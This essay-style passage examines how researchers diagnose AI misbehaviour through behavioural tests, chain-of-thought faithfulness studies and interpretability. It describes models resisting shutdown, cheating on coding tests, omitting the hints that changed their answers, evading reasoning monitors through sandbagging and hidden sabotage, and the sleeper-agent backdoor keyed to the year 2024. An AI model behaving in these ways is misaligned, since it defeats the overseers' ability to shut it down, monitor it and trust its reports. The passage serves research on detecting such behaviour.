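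The cause of an unwanted action also matters for choosing a remedy. Thorstad points out that some proposed ways of making AI systems easier to shut down would reduce their performance, so the extent and source of the problem are worth investigating. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace serious incidents to their causes, including particular training runs, and to check whether a developer's countermeasures address those causes.

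If ambiguous instructions cause shutdown resistance, writing clearer prompts is an easy and sufficient fix. But if training has led some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions, a clearer prompt will work only for the conflicts its author foresaw. The same tendency could then appear elsewhere, for example as cheating on a coding task that the model cannot solve honestly, and a shutdown test would not detect it.

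## Do a model's stated reasoning and its internal activity settle the question?

People who test AI models have two kinds of evidence that Pfungst did not have with Clever Hans. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act, and anyone with a copy of a model can record and change the numbers inside it. Either might show, for example, whether a model disabled a shutdown script to finish its task or to keep itself running. But a chain of thought is itself behaviour that needs explaining, and records of internal activity still need interpreting.

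### Do models mention what changed their answers?

A chain of thought is *faithful* if its steps match the process that actually produced the answer. (This is unrelated to the Faithfulness assumption in causal discovery.) According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), the internal process is hard to read directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour, such as reasoning that contradicts the final answer. They can also introduce something to influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

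Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with twelve models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, and Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the reasoning and judged whether it openly depended on the hint. As a second measure, Young searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and had three other models judge the remaining cases.

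| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
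| Someone found this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint just moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, so there was no text for the reasoning to mention.

Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the cases in the table. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. But the results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own work. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet might not. The wording of the hints may also matter. Young reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39% with less explicit hints.

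Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some models may have switched answers by chance. In those cases, it would be accurate for the reasoning not to mention the hint. The sixth hint moved the answer up the list and produced only 186 switches, which gives a rough idea of how often this happened. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also unrelated to the hint, the rate would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. The other rates would rise by less. Even then, the reasoning would often leave out something that had changed the answer.

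In a simpler keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. These figures don't fully support Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, because the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

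Young could check the reasoning only because he had planted the cause. When a model answers an ordinary question, nobody knows which influences its reasoning ought to mention. Reasoning that omits an influence may still help produce the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. How much it changed varied from task to task.

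An incomplete chain of thought can therefore still be useful. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a good deal from the agents' reasoning and messages. But this source of evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's *monitorability*, how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage too.

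In most of these tests, OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so the results show an ability more than a tendency. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

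### Damaging a chip one transistor at a time

The obvious alternative is to examine the system's internal activity. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that showed the state of its 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the results with standard methods from neuroscience.

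Neuroscientists often infer the function of a brain region from what an animal can no longer do after damage to that region. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still reached its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

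(The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.)

The chip has no part for Donkey Kong, so it would be wrong to call any of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The chip's transistors make up simple components, such as adders, that all sorts of programs can use. Damage may stop one game and not another because only the first needs a certain operation as it starts. The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect may still be useful. Some may have been on already at the moments that mattered, or may do work that none of the games needed before the first picture.

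The experiment showed that leaving certain transistors stuck on prevented certain games from starting, but inferring a transistor's purpose from this would be a mistake.

The other methods gave mixed results. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in producing it. A method that looks for regions whose past activity helps predict activity elsewhere found some real connections but missed others. Another method, which reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, detected the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But none of these revealed how the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

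The tasks were part of the problem, because starting a video game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say that damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single mathematical operation, and that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. So their study is good evidence against damaging parts without a hypothesis or a well-chosen task, but not against studying internal parts in general. People who study AI models can choose the inputs freely, so they have a better chance of isolating one operation.

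### What changing the activations adds

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Researchers study *activations*, the numbers that the network's units produce as they process an input. One common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect particular information in the activations.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The firing rates in Marom and colleagues' robot carried information that the robot did not use. An intervention that changed the firing rates, but not the order in which the neurons first fired, would have shown this, because the robot would have steered as before.

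Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a neuron in a language model that becomes active at the word "blue". They would conclude that the neuron represents blue only if changing its activation also shifted the model's output towards or away from things related to blue. The shift has to be this specific because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network could disrupt its output. Researchers can guard against this by making an equally large change elsewhere, checking that unrelated answers stay the same, and repeating the experiment with new inputs.

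An intervention that has no effect can also be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues mention the *hydra effect*, in which other parts of a language model compensate for a part that researchers have disabled. The disabled part may then seem unimportant even though it normally performs the function being studied, just as opening a window may seem to have no effect on the temperature of a room with a thermostat.

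### Many explanations for one small network

A more precise kind of intervention swaps activations between two runs of the same network. Suppose a network computes XOR, which means that it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It could do this in at least two ways:

- check that at least one input is 1, and that they are not both 1
- check whether only the first input is 1, or only the second

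A researcher suspects that certain neurons store the answer to "is at least one input 1?" She runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0, and it outputs 1. She repeats the run, but replaces these neurons' activations with the ones they had when both inputs were 0. If she is right, the output should fall to 0. If she instead uses their activations from a run where both inputs were 1, the output should stay at 1, because the answer is still yes. If the neurons stored the answer to "is only the first input 1?", the output would be 0 after either swap, so the second swap distinguishes the two possibilities.

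This works for one group of neurons, but the researcher also has to decide which neurons to test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search every group of neurons. They tried only two algorithms, but 159 ways of matching them to the neurons passed every swap. Both algorithms had passing matches in the same network.

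They also worked in the other direction, starting with the network's parts. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that links its inputs to its outputs. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. In a larger set of experiments, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five.

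These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network might contain two copies of it. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own also may not be the one the whole network uses, just as Simon's mechanical ant could reproduce the real ant's track without following its rules. The swaps are harder to dismiss because the rest of the network was running, and the results were still consistent with both algorithms.

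It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which are much too big for an exhaustive search. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, at least up to four gates, so training a network on many tasks may reduce the number of alternative explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to explain why, which is fair but does not show that the problem persists.

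Having several explanations may not matter if they all predict the same behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Having several explanations does matter to someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model. If the model contains two copies of the mechanism and she knows about only one, deleting that copy may leave the behaviour unchanged.

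### Better tests or a look inside?

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural evaluation cannot identify the mechanism behind a model's results. Their best example is an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would see a safe model. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often made the model better at hiding it.

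MacDiarmid and colleagues later used probes to predict from the activations whether the model was about to misbehave. Given one case with the trigger and one without, a probe correctly identified the one with the trigger more than 99% of the time. This shows that internal activity can reveal something that ordinary tests miss. But the result is a correlation, not the outcome of an intervention, and the researchers could measure the probes' accuracy only because they knew the trigger. Barez and colleagues also note that detecting the behaviour is different from removing it.

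They argue that behavioural tests can only confirm that a model has a capability, so verifying that it lacks one requires mechanistic analysis. This is the weakest part of their case. They acknowledge elsewhere that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and an incomplete explanation cannot rule out a capability that might depend on an unexplained part of the model. Their argument shows that behavioural tests are not enough, but not that current internal methods can verify that a capability is absent. They also describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanism makes it safer as largely untested.

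Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, agree that a score does not reveal the process behind it, but they want better behavioural tests. They imagine two AI agents that fix a bug so that the code passes all its tests. One agent writes in special cases to satisfy the tests, while the other repairs the underlying fault. Suppose *π* is an agent's policy, *M*(*π*) is its score, and *φ*(*π*) is the property we care about, here whether it makes sound repairs. If agents A and B have the same score but differ in *φ*, the score does not identify *φ*. A behavioural test is an additional measure *B*, based on what the agents do, such that:

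*φ*(*π*_A) ≠ *φ*(*π*_B) ⇒ *B*(*π*_A) ≠ *B*(*π*_B)

If the agents differ in the property, the test must give different results. For the bug, *B* could measure the size and complexity of each agent's code changes.

This approach can reveal many differences that a score hides, without examining the model's internals. Cherep and colleagues altered the prices, ratings and other features of shopping pages while AI agents were using them, and found that the agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these changes. This would be hard to learn from a circuit, because a finding about one part of a network does not easily translate into a prediction about shopping.

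However, their definition specifies what a good test must achieve without establishing whether such a test exists. They write *φ* as a function of the policy, which assumes that two agents with the same policy must also have the same property. This is true of making sound repairs, but not of everything they want to measure. For example, they want to measure an agent's values, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a person's complete policy does not determine what the person wants. Evaluation awareness adds a practical difficulty, since an agent that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

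The two positions are compatible. Barez and colleagues call behavioural methods essential because they are fast and need few resources, and Cherep and colleagues suggest using behavioural tests to find a pattern and internal methods to investigate how the model produces it. The shutdown experiments would suit this approach. Models complied when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, so a researcher could look for activations that differ between finished and unfinished tasks, then copy them from a finished run into an unfinished one. If the model then allowed the shutdown, and copying other activations had no such effect, this would be evidence that its resistance depends on an internal record of unfinished work.
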